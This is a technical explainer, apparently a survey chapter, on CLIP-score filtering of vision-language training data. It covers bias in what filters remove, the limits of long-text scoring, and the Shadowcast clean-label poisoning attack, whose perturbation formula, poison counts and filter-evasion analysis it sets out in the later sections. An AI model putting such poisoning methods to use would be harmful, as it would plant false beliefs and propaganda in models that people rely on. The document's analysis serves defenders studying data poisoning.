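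The LAION-style filter keeps only about 10 per cent of the pool, because requiring English removes roughly two thirds of the pairs that pass the score. To check whether its pool was as good as LAION's, DataComp applied this filter to it and trained a model on 130 million of the resulting pairs. The model reached 55.3 per cent, about the same as the 55.7 per cent reached by a model trained on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B.

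The last column of the table combines the score with a selection on the image alone:

1. Drop captions that are not in English or are very short.
2. Sort the remaining images into 100,000 clusters according to their CLIP embeddings.
3. For each image in ImageNet's training set, find the nearest cluster, and mark that cluster as wanted.
4. Keep the pairs whose images fall into wanted clusters and whose CLIP score is in the top 30 per cent.

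At the largest scale this left 1.4 billion pairs, released as DataComp-1B. A ViT-L/14 model trained on them reached 79.2 per cent on ImageNet. OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 reached 75.5 with the same amount of computation, and one trained on LAION-2B reached 73.1.

Some of that gain comes from choosing pictures like those in the test. At 128 million pairs, the extra selection raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, but the average across all 38 tests stayed at 32.8 per cent and the score for matching images with captions fell from 25.1 to 23.1. At the smallest scale, combining the two filters did worse than filtering by CLIP score alone, because only 1.4 million pairs were left.

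An attacker can easily satisfy the extra rule because it depends only on the image. A photograph of any common object that ImageNet covers, such as a dog or a car, will probably pass the rule whatever its caption is.

### Newer filters on the same benchmark

Selection methods are still usually compared with filtering by CLIP score alone. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation? (2026)* had an AI coding agent write its own filter and used the top 30 per cent of pairs by ViT-L/14 score as the baseline. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator (2025)* calls the CLIP score "a very strong baseline" and reports that its own selection method does not beat it.

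Others have improved on it by asking less of the score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Variance Alignment Score*, argue that a very low score reliably marks a bad pair but a high one does not mark an informative pair. They therefore dropped only about half the pool by score. They then ranked the rest by

VAS = fᵀ Σ f

where f is the image's embedding and Σ is a matrix computed from the embeddings of a reference set such as ImageNet. The result equals the average squared similarity between the image and the reference images, so it is high for pictures that share common features with the reference set. This improved the average over the 38 tests by 1.3 points compared with the best earlier strategies they tested against.

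Shechter and Carmon (2025) achieved the highest accuracy among these newer methods in *Filter Like You Test*. They reached 40.1 per cent on ImageNet with the 128-million pool, where the top 30 per cent by ViT-L/14 score gives 27.3, and 8.0 per cent with the smallest pool. They trained a scoring model to predict which pairs help, instead of deciding in advance what a good pair looks like. The scoring model gives each pair in a batch a weight. A CLIP model takes one training step using those weights, then classifies labelled ImageNet images. The program works backwards from the errors to adjust the scoring model, so that pairs that reduced the errors get more weight next time.

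On its own, this scoring model reached only 31.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 35.9 per cent when Shechter and Carmon combined it with eleven other scores, using the same training method to set the weights. The two plain CLIP scores got small weights, 0.08 for ViT-B/32 and 0.21 for ViT-L/14, compared with 0.80 for a filter network they had trained for the purpose. Leaving out any one of the twelve scores lowered accuracy, so the plain scores still contributed.

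The remaining gain came from repeating the best pairs more often. Keeping the top 20 per cent means the model trains on each pair five or six times. Shechter and Carmon instead drew pairs at random in proportion to their predicted usefulness and lowered a pair's chances each time they drew it. Their final dataset had about 26 million different pairs, and some appeared up to 56 times.

The method was not tested on poisoned data, but a poisoned pair that such a filter rates highly would also be repeated dozens of times, a problem that accuracy tests would not show. The gain is also concentrated on ImageNet, which supplied the labelled images for training the filter. The average over all 38 tests was 37.5 per cent, 4.7 points above the top-30-per-cent baseline, while the ImageNet gain was almost 13 points.

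Comparisons across years need some caution because the images keep disappearing from the web. Shechter and Carmon could download 119 million of the 128 million pairs, and they found that the missing data lowered earlier methods' scores by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data (2025)* reports that 22.3 per cent of the links in that pool were dead by June 2024. The agent experiment of 2026 had only 8.77 million of the smallest pool's 12.8 million pairs. The effect of missing data is far too small to explain a 13-point difference, but it could explain a difference of half a point.

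### Whose pairs the filter removes

Hong and colleagues measured which kinds of pairs the filter discards, which accuracy on the 38 tests does not show. They applied the top-30-per-cent filter, with ViT-L/14 and a cut-off of 0.243, to the 12.8 million pairs of the smallest pool and compared *pass rates*, the share of each kind of pair that survives. A group with a pass rate below 30 per cent makes up a smaller part of the dataset after filtering than before.

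Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter much less often than captions containing the other identity words searched for. By contrast, 61 per cent of captions containing "woman" or "women" passed.

Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-analysis software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Images the software labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Male-labelled images outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1 per cent before filtering and by 63.9 per cent afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce. Older women passed less often than older men, but among the youngest people the filter kept more girls than boys.

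The pattern for race is more complicated. Hong and colleagues grouped the same faces by their CLIP-embedding similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter removed images in the Asian group most often, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. The White group contained two thirds of the images, so here the filter did not simply favour the majority.

Language made the largest difference. English captions were 35.5 per cent of a random sample and passed 48 per cent of the time. Since the filter keeps 30 per cent overall, about 20 per cent of the other captions must have passed. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often. One would expect this from an encoder that OpenAI trained on English text, and *DataComp* also reports that higher-scoring pairs are more often English. Websites from Western countries also passed more often than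 others. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, this gap narrowed but did not always disappear.

These figures have limits, most of which Hong and colleagues state. Software guessed the gender and age of the people in the pictures, and such software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Identity words are only a rough sign of what a pair is about. A low pass rate also doesn't prove that CLIP scored two equally good captions differently, since some websites may write better alt-text than others, though the filter discards the same pairs in either case.

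There is less evidence about downstream effects, but *DataComp* reports one relevant result. On a test with photographs of household items from around the world, models with higher average accuracy had a larger gap between that average and their accuracy on the worst-served income group. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting (2026)* found a related bias when synthetic images are selected by CLIP score, which favors typical examples of a class and leaves out unusual ones.

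The websites with the highest pass rates were mostly stock-photo agencies and online shops. Their captions tend to name exactly what is in the picture, and Hessel and colleagues had found that the CLIP score favours literal captions. An attacker can write captions in the same style.

Hong and colleagues also give an example of CLIP scores being a poor guide to harm. Of about 400,000 pairs whose websites they could classify, 4,104 came from sites with pornographic, extremist or violent content. The CLIP filter passed 1,038 of these, or 25 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent it passed from the pool as a whole. The filter did better on sexually explicit captions, removing 200 of the 211 they found, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

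### What filtering does to the share of poison

Suppose a curator has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 500 are poisoned. The poison makes up 0.05 per cent of the data. The curator keeps the top 30 per cent, which is 300,000 pairs. The poison's new share is

new share = old share × (pass rate of the poison / share of all pairs kept)

A filter that keeps the top-scoring 30 per cent of a million pairs leaves 300,000. If 500 of the million are poisoned and score like the clean ones, about 150 of them pass, so their share stays at 0.05 per cent. If all 500 score above the cut-off, the filter discards 700,000 clean pairs and no poisoned ones, and the poisoned share rises to about 0.17 per cent.

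Even an attacker who doesn't try to raise the score might end up between these two results. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, English captions pass about 48 per cent of the time. If 500 poisoned pairs with ordinary English captions passed at that rate, 240 would survive and make up 0.08 per cent of the pairs kept.

Real poisoned pairs may not all score alike, so the table below adds a mixed attack, in which 400 of the poisoned pairs have captions that plainly don't match their images and score in the bottom half of the pool. The other 100 match well enough to score in the top tenth. Each cell gives the number of poisoned pairs that survive and their share of the filtered data.

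| Share of pairs kept | Poison scores like clean data | All poison above the cut-off | 400 in the bottom half, 100 in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 (0.05%) | 500 (0.05%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Top 50% | 250 (0.05%) | 500 (0.10%) | 100 (0.02%) |
| Top 30% | 150 (0.05%) | 500 (0.17%) | 100 (0.03%) |
| Top 10% | 50 (0.05%) | 500 (0.50%) | 100 (0.10%) |

In the mixed attack, a threshold that keeps the top 50 per cent of pairs greatly reduces the poison's share of the data. Every stricter threshold leaves a larger share than that, and at 10 per cent the share is twice what it was with no filter. Raising a threshold removes the pairs between the old cut-off and the new one. The poison's share falls if those pairs contain a larger proportion of poison than the data kept so far, and rises if they contain a smaller one. A stricter threshold should therefore help against visibly mismatched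 pairs until it has removed them, and after that it should raise the poison's share if the remaining poison scores high.

The number of surviving pairs matters as well as their share. In the first column, filtering to 30 per cent cuts the poisoned pairs from 500 to 150. But if the training run stays the same length, as it does in DataComp, the model trains on each remaining pair 3.3 times, so it still processes a poisoned pair about 500 times, as often as it would without the filter. If all 500 pass the cut-off, that rises to about 1,670 times. Whether 150 pairs shown repeatedly do less damage than 500 different ones will depend on the attack.

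Tuning the threshold on benchmark accuracy cannot reveal any of this. A backdoored model misbehaves only when the attacker's patch is present, so it can do well on all 38 tests, and the same threshold will look best whichever column of the table describes the data.

Curators could also drop the pairs with the highest scores, which DataComp did with little or no loss of accuracy. This would catch poisoned pairs that an attacker had pushed to extreme scores. But an attacker can aim for a lower score, since with ViT-B/32 any score between about 0.281 and 0.325 is in the top 30 per cent but outside the top 10 per cent.

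## Long generated dialogues: why the score is noisy

LAION and DataComp applied the CLIP score to alt-text, but the texts used in visual instruction tuning are much longer. LLaVA, an open vision-language model released in 2023, is the standard example. Its developers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write conversations about pictures, detailed descriptions of them, and answers based on reasoning about them.

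A curator could run the same CLIP check on long generated dialogues. Some poisoned examples would pass because their text matches the image, as in the Shadowcast attack. The score is also noisy on long dialogues. It varies for reasons that have little to do with whether the text is true of the image, so a dialogue with false statements can score higher than an accurate one.

The score is noisy partly because long texts exceed CLIP's 77-token limit, which is only about three to four sentences. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in several caption datasets with CLIP's own tokeniser. COCO captions average 13.5 tokens, while those in ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million images with long model-written descriptions, average 168.6.

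### One dialogue, turn by turn

Suppose a photograph shows a red bicycle leaning against a bakery window, and a language model has written five questions and answers about it.

The first question in the dialogue is what is leaning against the window, and the answer is "A red bicycle with a basket." Like alt-text, this answer names things in the picture, and on its own it would probably score about as well as a COCO caption.

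Suppose a generated dialogue about a picture of a bicycle includes the question "Is anyone riding the bicycle?" and the answer "No." The answer is correct and useful for training, but neither "No" nor "Yes" names anything visible, so changing it to a false "Yes" would probably hardly move the score. If the curator scores the question and answer together, the text mentions somebody riding, which the picture doesn't show.

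The third question is what the basket could be for. The answer, that it could carry bread or groceries home, is a sensible inference, but the groceries aren't in the photograph. Most reasoning answers are like this, and Hessel and colleagues found the score unreliable on captions that the picture alone can't confirm.

Then the dialogue moves to general knowledge, with a question about why cyclists wear helmets. The answer is that a helmet lowers the risk of a head injury. There is no helmet in the picture, so the score is likely to be low, and it would be about as low if the answer were that helmets raise the risk. Both versions use nearly the same words, and the photograph doesn't show which one is right.

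Finally, the user asks for a detailed description. The answer describes the bicycle, the shelves of bread and the street in about 100 words. One sentence mentions a grey cat asleep on the doorstep, but there is no cat in the picture. This answer makes more claims that can be checked against the picture than the other four combined.

If the curator scores the whole dialogue as one text, the cat has no effect on the score. The four short exchanges and the last question take up about 60 tokens. The start and end markers take up two of the 77 token positions, which leaves about 15 for the description. That is enough for a first sentence such as "The photograph shows a red bicycle leaning against the window of a bakery," and the software cuts off the rest.

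### False details past the 77-token limit

Errors in model-written descriptions tend to appear some way into the text. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, compared captions from six models, including LLaVA-1.5, with detailed human descriptions of 198 images. A language model split each human description into claims. A verifier then recorded which claims each generated caption supported, contradicted or left out, and in which sentence.

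Contradictions were most common in the middle of a caption. On average, the share of sentences that contradicted the human description was 10 percentage points higher in the middle half than in the first quarter, and for LLaVA-1.5 it was 22 points higher. Hu and colleagues explain that captions usually begin with the obvious objects, and the models then make mistakes when they add finer details.

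The endings were vague. Sentences that neither supported nor contradicted any claim, such as a remark on the calm atmosphere, made up 10 per cent of the first quarter and 28 per cent of the last. Some of these may be true details that the human writer left out, so the figures may overstate the amount of filler.

ShareGPT4V captions average 168.6 tokens. At that length, the 77-token window covers the first quarter of the caption and most of the second. It leaves out all of the third quarter, which is half of the stretch where contradictions were most common.

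Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, measured how much altering a long caption changes its score. They needed pairs of good and bad captions to train a *reward model*, which grades the answers of other models. They took human-written captions averaging 150 words and made a damaged copy of each. Some copies had a colour, number, size or position word changed. Others ended with the last part of another image's caption, or had their sentences reordered and some dropped.

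They then scored both versions against the image with ViT-B/32, the encoder LAION used for its check. Across 22,000 pairs, the median score was 0.303 for the original captions and 0.294 for the damaged ones. The score stayed the same for 43 per cent of the pairs because the edit lay beyond the encoder's text window.

At roughly 1.2 tokens per word, the window covers about the first 63 words, so a single changed word at a random place in a 150-word caption would fall outside it more than half the time. The actual percentage is lower, probably because some edits changed several places at once and many captions were shorter than the average.

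A fall in the median score from 0.303 to 0.294 makes little difference to a filter. Both medians are above the 0.28 threshold that LAION-5B used for English pairs. By DataComp's cut-offs for the same encoder, a caption scoring 0.303 is in about the top 19 per cent of the pool, and one scoring 0.294 is in about the top 23 per cent. A threshold of 0.294 would remove half of the damaged captions, but probably also nearly half of the originals.

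These numbers slightly understate CLIP's sensitivity to falsehood, because some of the edits only reordered sentences, which doesn't make any of them untrue. But in a smaller set of 15,000 pairs that Li and colleagues built the same way, only a tenth of the edits were reorderings, and about two thirds changed individual words. The captions were plain descriptions, whereas dialogues also contain questions and general knowledge, so their scores are likely to be noisier.

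### The opening sentence counts for most

The encoder also weights text inside the window unevenly. Lavoie and colleagues tested this on *retrieval*, the task of matching a caption to its image, or an image to its caption, among thousands of candidates. They used the first two sentences of each caption in DOCCI, a set of images with long human-written descriptions. These sentences average 46.6 tokens, so they fit within the window.

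In one experiment, researchers put the sentence "This is a photo." in front of the caption one to five times. This adds no information and nothing false, but it moves the useful words further back. Retrieval got worse for all four models tested: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which are similar encoders trained with a different loss. For the two Google models, it got much worse after only one or two extra sentences. A dialogue that begins with small talk or a general question would probably have the same effect on the description that follows.

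Swapping the two sentences also hurt retrieval on DOCCI for every model, and SigLIP 2 lost 8.5 percentage points. But the effect depends on the data. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 city scenes, the swap changed OpenAI CLIP's results by only +0.1 and −1.3 points in the two retrieval directions. Lavoie and colleagues suggest this may be because the model did worse on that set to begin with.

They trace the bias to the training captions. CLIP learned mostly from pairs with a single short sentence, so training did little to make it use later positions. Long captions don't correct this by themselves, since people and language models tend to begin with a one-sentence summary of the scene. An encoder can pick the right caption from the summary alone and learn little from the rest.

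Text in instruction data often starts with the main subject, as detailed descriptions normally do. If that first sentence is right, the text can get a good CLIP score whatever follows.

### One vector for many facts

The score may barely change even when a false detail lies inside the window and near the start. A text gets one vector whether it states one fact or twenty, so a single fact has less influence on the vector's direction when there are many others. Li and colleagues found that three quarters of the damaged captions scored less than 0.008 below their originals.

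CLIP is also weak on small details in short texts. *β-CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results on FG-OVD, a benchmark that gives a model one part of an image, one correct description and ten slightly wrong ones. On the hardest version, CLIP picked the correct description 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for guessing. A curator scores the whole image instead, but there is no obvious reason why that would make a small detail easier to check.

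The 87.2 per cent that Hessel and colleagues found for captions with one wrong noun came from an easier test, with only two options and a wrong noun that named a different object. Zohra and colleagues cite earlier work which found that CLIP's embeddings contain information about colour, material and pattern, but that training made an object's general category dominate. A false statement about an object in the picture is therefore harder to catch than the mention of an object that isn't there.

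### Scoring each sentence and taking the average

The obvious way around the window is to cut the text into pieces that fit. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Captioning*, did this for a dataset of about 10 million images, with captions written by LLaVA-1.6. Their procedure was:

1. If a caption has 77 tokens or fewer, score it whole.
2. If it is longer, split it into sentences and score each sentence against the image.
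3. Use the average of the sentence scores as the caption's score.
4. Within each type of caption, drop the 5 per cent with the lowest scores.

They set a separate cut-off for each type because the types scored so differently. The table shows the average scores that the CLIP model DFN-5B gave about a million of the images. DFN-5B's scores are not comparable with LAION's thresholds.

| Type of caption | Average length in words | Average CLIP score |
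|---|---|---|
| Original web caption | 17.4 | 0.36 |
| Short model-written caption | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Detailed model-written caption | 110.3 | 0.26 |
| How several similar objects are arranged | 35.8 | 0.23 |

The same model wrote the short and detailed captions for the same images, yet the detailed ones score 0.07 lower. Part of this gap reflects real errors, since Hsieh and colleagues observed that invented details were a particular problem in the detailed captions. But a sentence about one corner of a picture also tends to score lower than a summary of the whole, even if it is accurate. Length is not the only factor, because the captions about arrangement are only a third as long as the detailed ones but have the lowest average in the table.

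A single threshold for a mixture of short answers and long descriptions would mostly remove the long descriptions. Setting a separate threshold for each type avoids this, but the filter then drops the same share of every type, regardless of quality.

Averaging has a more basic weakness. If a text has n sentences and one of them becomes false, the average falls by

(score of the true sentence − score of the false one) / n

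Suppose a description has ten sentences that each score 0.28, and someone replaces one of them with a false sentence that scores 0.15. The average drops by 0.013, from 0.28 to 0.267. With 30 sentences, it would drop by only about 0.004. If the false sentence just calls a red bicycle blue, its score may fall by about 0.02, and the average of the ten sentences by 0.002.

A curator could instead look at the lowest-scoring sentence, which would make one bad sentence stand out, but accurate dialogues also contain low-scoring sentences. The table uses invented scores to compare three texts of ten sentences each. The last is a dialogue with five sentences that describe the picture and five accurate answers about things outside it, such as the answer about helmets.

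| Text | Average | Lowest sentence | Highest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The same description with one false sentence | 0.267 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Accurate dialogue, half of it about things outside the picture | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With either the average or the lowest score, any cut-off strict enough to drop the false description also drops the accurate dialogue. With the highest score, all three texts get the same result. Hsieh and colleagues compared the average with the maximum for retrieval, matching each image with many captions at once. They found that the maximum handled low scores better. That helps when searching for an image, but a filter using the maximum would pass any text with one high-scoring sentence.

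Splitting also takes sentences out of their context. "It is parked outside" means little without the sentence about the bicycle, and "No." is scored on its own. A curator could first remove the sentences that make no visible claim and score only the rest, but this would require another model to identify those sentences, and the answer about helmets would go unchecked.

### Encoders that read longer texts

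Another remedy is to enlarge the window. CLIP's text encoder marks each token's position by adding a learned vector, and it has only 77 of these. Long-CLIP, an extended version of CLIP, keeps the first 20 and stretches the other 57 to four times as many by filling in values between neighbouring vectors, which gives 20 + 4 × 57 = 248 positions. The model was then trained further on ShareGPT4V's long captions.

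Several later encoders use the same stretched positions. FineLIP also matches individual words with small image patches, and SmartCLIP learns which parts of the image vector matter for a given text. Lavoie and colleagues built their own version, DeBias-CLIP, by changing the training captions. In one of the two texts paired with each image, they removed the summary sentence, kept some of the remaining sentences in random order, and added a random amount of padding at the start.

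The table gives the share of captions for which each encoder ranked the right image first. Lavoie and colleagues reported these results for models of the same size.

| Encoder | Long captions, Urban1k | Long captions, DOCCI | Short captions, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| Long-CLIP | 79.5% | 71.4% | 40.4% |
| SmartCLIP | 87.4% | 78.0% | 42.4% |
| FineLIP | 90.0% | 78.1% | 40.4% |
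| DeBias-CLIP | 93.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

These are large gains, and a curator scoring long text should probably use one of the newer encoders rather than the original. But a longer window doesn't remove the bias towards the beginning of the text. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of the DOCCI captions, Long-CLIP's accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, and it fell by 17.1 when they deleted the first sentence. DeBias-CLIP lost only 3.5 points from the swap. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after the same training.

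On DOCCI, Long-CLIP's average similarity between an image and the first sentence of its caption was 0.320, compared with 0.308 for the whole caption. Adding several sentences of accurate detail lowered the score slightly, so a threshold on Long-CLIP's scores would still favour short summaries.

The choice of training captions also matters a lot. In *MulCLIP*, Truong, Ta Quang and colleagues (2026) trained FineLIP on about 9,600 DOCCI captions, and it found the right Urban1k image 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent after training on ShareGPT4V. Their own encoder, which matches whole captions, single sentences and single words with the image, reached 77.3 per cent after the same DOCCI training. They also warn that relying heavily on model-written captions may pass on the writing model's biases and invented details. If so, an encoder trained on such captions might give high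 scores to the same mistakes that language models tend to make in instruction data.

Zohra and colleagues and Truong and colleagues also report that training on long captions can weaken a model on short ones. The encoders in the table avoid this on COCO, and Long-CLIP and DeBias-CLIP do so partly by training on shorter texts too. Instruction data contains long and short texts, often in the same dialogue, so a check encoder has to handle both.

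All of these models still often miss small false details. Zohra and colleagues trained β-CLIP to match sentences and phrases with the relevant parts of the image. It chose the right description 30.9 per cent of the time on the hardest FG-OVD test, up from CLIP's 12.0. FG-CLIP, a much larger effort that trained on labelled image regions and deliberately wrong captions, reached 46.1 per cent.

Retrieval is also a somewhat different task from filtering a dataset. To find the right image among thousands, an encoder needs only enough of the text to tell that image from the others, and one false sentence rarely gets in the way. A filter has to detect that false sentence, and it has to apply a single threshold to scores for texts about different images. A high retrieval score is good evidence that an encoder uses long text, but much weaker evidence that it would work as a filter.

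Long-CLIP's 248-token window may also still be too short. The invented bicycle dialogue fits, at about 190 tokens, when it includes one description of 131 tokens (the average for LLaVA-1.6's detailed captions). It would not fit with a second description of the same length.

### Whether the score predicts useful training data

A noisy score could still be useful if higher-scoring texts made better training data on average. Li and colleagues tested this on their long human captions. They trained the reward model separately on the quarter of captions with the highest CLIP scores, a random quarter, and the quarter with the lowest scores, then measured how often each version agreed with the correct judgement on two benchmarks.

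| Captions used for training | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring quarter | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Random quarter | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 67.8% | 68.2% |

The random quarter did best on both, but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. VL-RewardBench has only 1,247 test pairs, so each of its figures has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. At most, we can conclude that selecting by CLIP score did not help.

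The experiment is only indirect evidence about instruction data. The captions were human-written descriptions that presumably already matched their images well, so there may have been few bad pairs to find. The filter might do better on a dataset with many plain mismatches, such as dialogues attached to the wrong image, because then the opening sentence would be wrong too. Hsieh and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 5 per cent, but their results don't show whether this helped, because they filtered all the caption formats they compared.

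Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from changes that barely affect the CLIP score. From their pairs of original and damaged captions, they selected the 5,000 whose two CLIP scores were furthest apart and another 5,000 whose scores were nearly the same. They used each set to train a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, then tested it on choosing the answer with fewer invented details. The vision-language model alone was right 52.2 per cent of the time. Training on the pairs with very different scores raised this to 76.5 per cent, and training on the pairs with similar scores raised it nearly as much, to 72.1 per cent.

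## Shadowcast: poisoned pairs that really do match

A person can compare a long generated dialogue with its picture and find mistakes that a CLIP check misses, such as a mention of a cat that isn't in the picture. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on visual instruction tuning that leaves no such mistakes. Each poisoned example is a photograph with a text that describes it correctly. The attacker alters the photograph by an amount too small to see, and the alteration changes what the victim model learns from the pair.

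Earlier poisoning attacks on image–text models, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, used dirty-label pairs. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) added 125 poisoned pairs, 0.08 per cent of the total, to CLIP's fine-tuning data to change which image the model returned for captions about sheep. Image and text embeddings were further apart for mismatched pairs than for clean ones, a difference that a filter can use. Xu and colleagues add that instruction data is usually of much higher quality than web data, so a clean-label attack is more practical.

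### How the attack works

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a car's check-engine light (A) for a low-fuel light (B). The attacker collects pictures of both and builds every poisoned example from a picture of B.

Shadowcast creates the text first. A vision-language model captions the clean picture of B, and a language model rewrites the caption so that it clearly mentions B. One resulting text accurately describes a picture of a car's instrument panel with a low-fuel light on the fuel gauge.

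The attacker then looks for an altered picture x_p that solves

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_A)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_B‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x_B is the clean picture of B, x_A is a picture of A, and F is the vision encoder the attacker can access. The first term is the distance between F's features for the altered picture and for x_A, so minimising it makes F encode the altered picture much as it encodes a picture of A. The second term is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε caps it. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8 on a 0–255 brightness scale, and the altered pictures they print look almost identical to the originals.

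The attack works because developers usually freeze the vision encoder during visual instruction tuning and train only the language model and the part that connects the two. The language model receives only the encoder's features, not the photograph. In a poisoned example, it receives features like those of a check-engine light together with a text about a low-fuel light, and training teaches it to produce that text for those features. Since the encoder doesn't change, a user's ordinary photograph of a check-engine light later produces similar features, and the model answers that the car needs fuel.

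Shadowcast affects people who use the model normally, because it needs no patch on the user's photograph and no special phrase in the question. It is not a backdoor in the sense used by Carlini and Terzis.

The formula contains no text and no CLIP score, so the attacker does nothing to raise the score, unlike in attacks that optimise an image toward a chosen text. If a Shadowcast pair passes a CLIP check, that is because an accurate description of a picture usually scores well.

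### Thirty to fifty examples among 3,500

Xu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions, which MiniGPT-4's developers had also used for fine-tuning. They added between 5 and 200 poisoned examples and tried four substitutions.

| Pictures the model should get wrong (A) | What it should take them for (B) |
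|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light |
| Hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food |
| Children playing video games | An activity that is good for physical health |

The first two are *label attacks*, which aim to make the model give the wrong name. An attack counts as successful when the answer mentions B and not A. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking questions such as "Who is this person?" about 200 pictures of each A that they had not used to make the poison.

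With 30 poisoned examples, under 1 per cent of the data, the label attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. With 50, the success rate was over 95 per cent for Trump and over 80 per cent for the engine light. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on two standard visual question-answering benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

The other two are *persuasion attacks*, which aim to make the model give a misleading account of an image. Asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, one poisoned model said yes and praised the fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the attacker's aim and agreed with human judges on 99 per cent of 270 answers for each task. The clean model already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test pictures, so the success rates for video games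 need a different baseline.

A label attack needs so few examples that it can succeed even after a filter removes most of them. If an attacker inserts 200 and the filter catches three quarters, 50 remain, and 50 were enough for success rates above 80 and 95 per cent.

### Poison made with a different model

An attacker may not know which model the victim will train. Xu and colleagues therefore made poisoned images with the encoders of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, two other open vision-language models, and used those images to poison LLaVA-1.5. The attack was weaker but generally still worked. Success rose with the number of poisoned examples in every case except one, the junk-food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2. The paper gives these success rates only in charts.

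The three models have different vision encoders, so the result implies that an alteration made for one encoder must sometimes affect another. Such alterations should sometimes affect the encoder used for filtering too.

JPEG compression can damage these small alterations, but compressing images before training gives a curator only limited protection. When Xu and colleagues compressed all the training images, the attack remained effective in three of the four tasks, and designing the poison to withstand compression strengthened the attack in most cases.

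### When the check encoder is a different one

Let G(x) be the check encoder's embedding of an image x, and T(t) its embedding of a text t, both scaled to length 1. The CLIP score is then the dot product G(x) · T(t). If t_B is the true text about B, the altered picture's score obeys two inequalities:

|score(x_p, t_B) − score(x_B, t_B)| ≤ ‖G(x_p) − G(x_B)‖

|score(x_p, t_B) − score(x_A, t_B)| ≤ ‖G(x_p) − G(x_A)‖

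For the same caption, the scores of the altered picture and the clean picture of B can't differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. The same limit applies to the altered picture and the picture of A. So the altered picture's score depends on where the check encoder places it.

Suppose the curator uses ViT-B/32, as LAION did, and the alteration doesn't transfer to it. The altered picture's embedding then stays close to the clean one's. If the cosine between them is 0.99, the distance is about 0.14. Under the inequality, the score could change by that much, but only if the embedding moves straight towards or away from the text. Because ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, a move of 0.14 in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.006.

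DataComp's cut-offs for the top 20 and top 30 per cent of its pool are 0.019 apart with this encoder, so a change of 0.006 would push only a few borderline pairs below a threshold. The altered pair would score about as well as the clean pair, whose caption accurately describes its image.

A pair's score would depend on its text. In the test with damaged captions, most undamaged originals scored above LAION-5B's threshold with this encoder. The Shadowcast texts are shorter and mostly name visible things, so many should pass too. Some would fail, for the same reasons some clean descriptions fail.

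If the alteration transfers to the check encoder, the score may drop. This is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder, because an alteration that works on many encoders is more likely to affect the check as well as the victim. A curator can also run the check with the victim's own encoder.

### When the check uses the victim's own encoder

This check is possible for LLaVA-1.5 because its vision encoder is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, in the version for images 336 pixels wide, and OpenAI published the matching text encoder. A curator who plans to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 can therefore compute CLIP scores with the same encoder that the attacker tried to fool. The check isn't available for vision-language models whose encoders learned from images alone, because those encoders have no matching text encoder.

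Suppose the attack works perfectly and moves the embedding used for the score all the way to A. The distance on the right of the second inequality is then zero, so the altered picture gets exactly the score that a picture of A would get with the text about B. A person still sees a matching pair, but with this encoder it scores the same as a dirty-label pair. The more closely the attacker matches A, the lower the score should fall.

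The ordinary ViT-L/14 that DataComp used is probably an intermediate case. OpenAI made the 336-pixel version by training that model a little longer on larger images, so many alterations should affect the two similarly. A curator who filters with DataComp's encoder may unintentionally come close to a same-encoder check.

### Two politicians, two plates of food

A real alteration may move the embedding only part of the way. Let w be the share of the way from B to A, s_B the clean picture's score with the text, s_A the score of the picture of A with the same text, and c the cosine between the two pictures' embeddings. If the altered picture's embedding lies on the straight line between them, its score is

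score = [(1 − w) s_B + w s_A] / √[(1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)c]

The denominator scales the mixed embedding back to length 1. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible values. The clean pair scores 0.27 in both columns. In the first column, A and B are very different (s_A = 0.05, c = 0.5). In the second, they are similar (s_A = 0.20, c = 0.8).

| Share of the way to A | Score when A and B differ | Score when A and B are alike |
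|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| A quarter | 0.239 | 0.263 |
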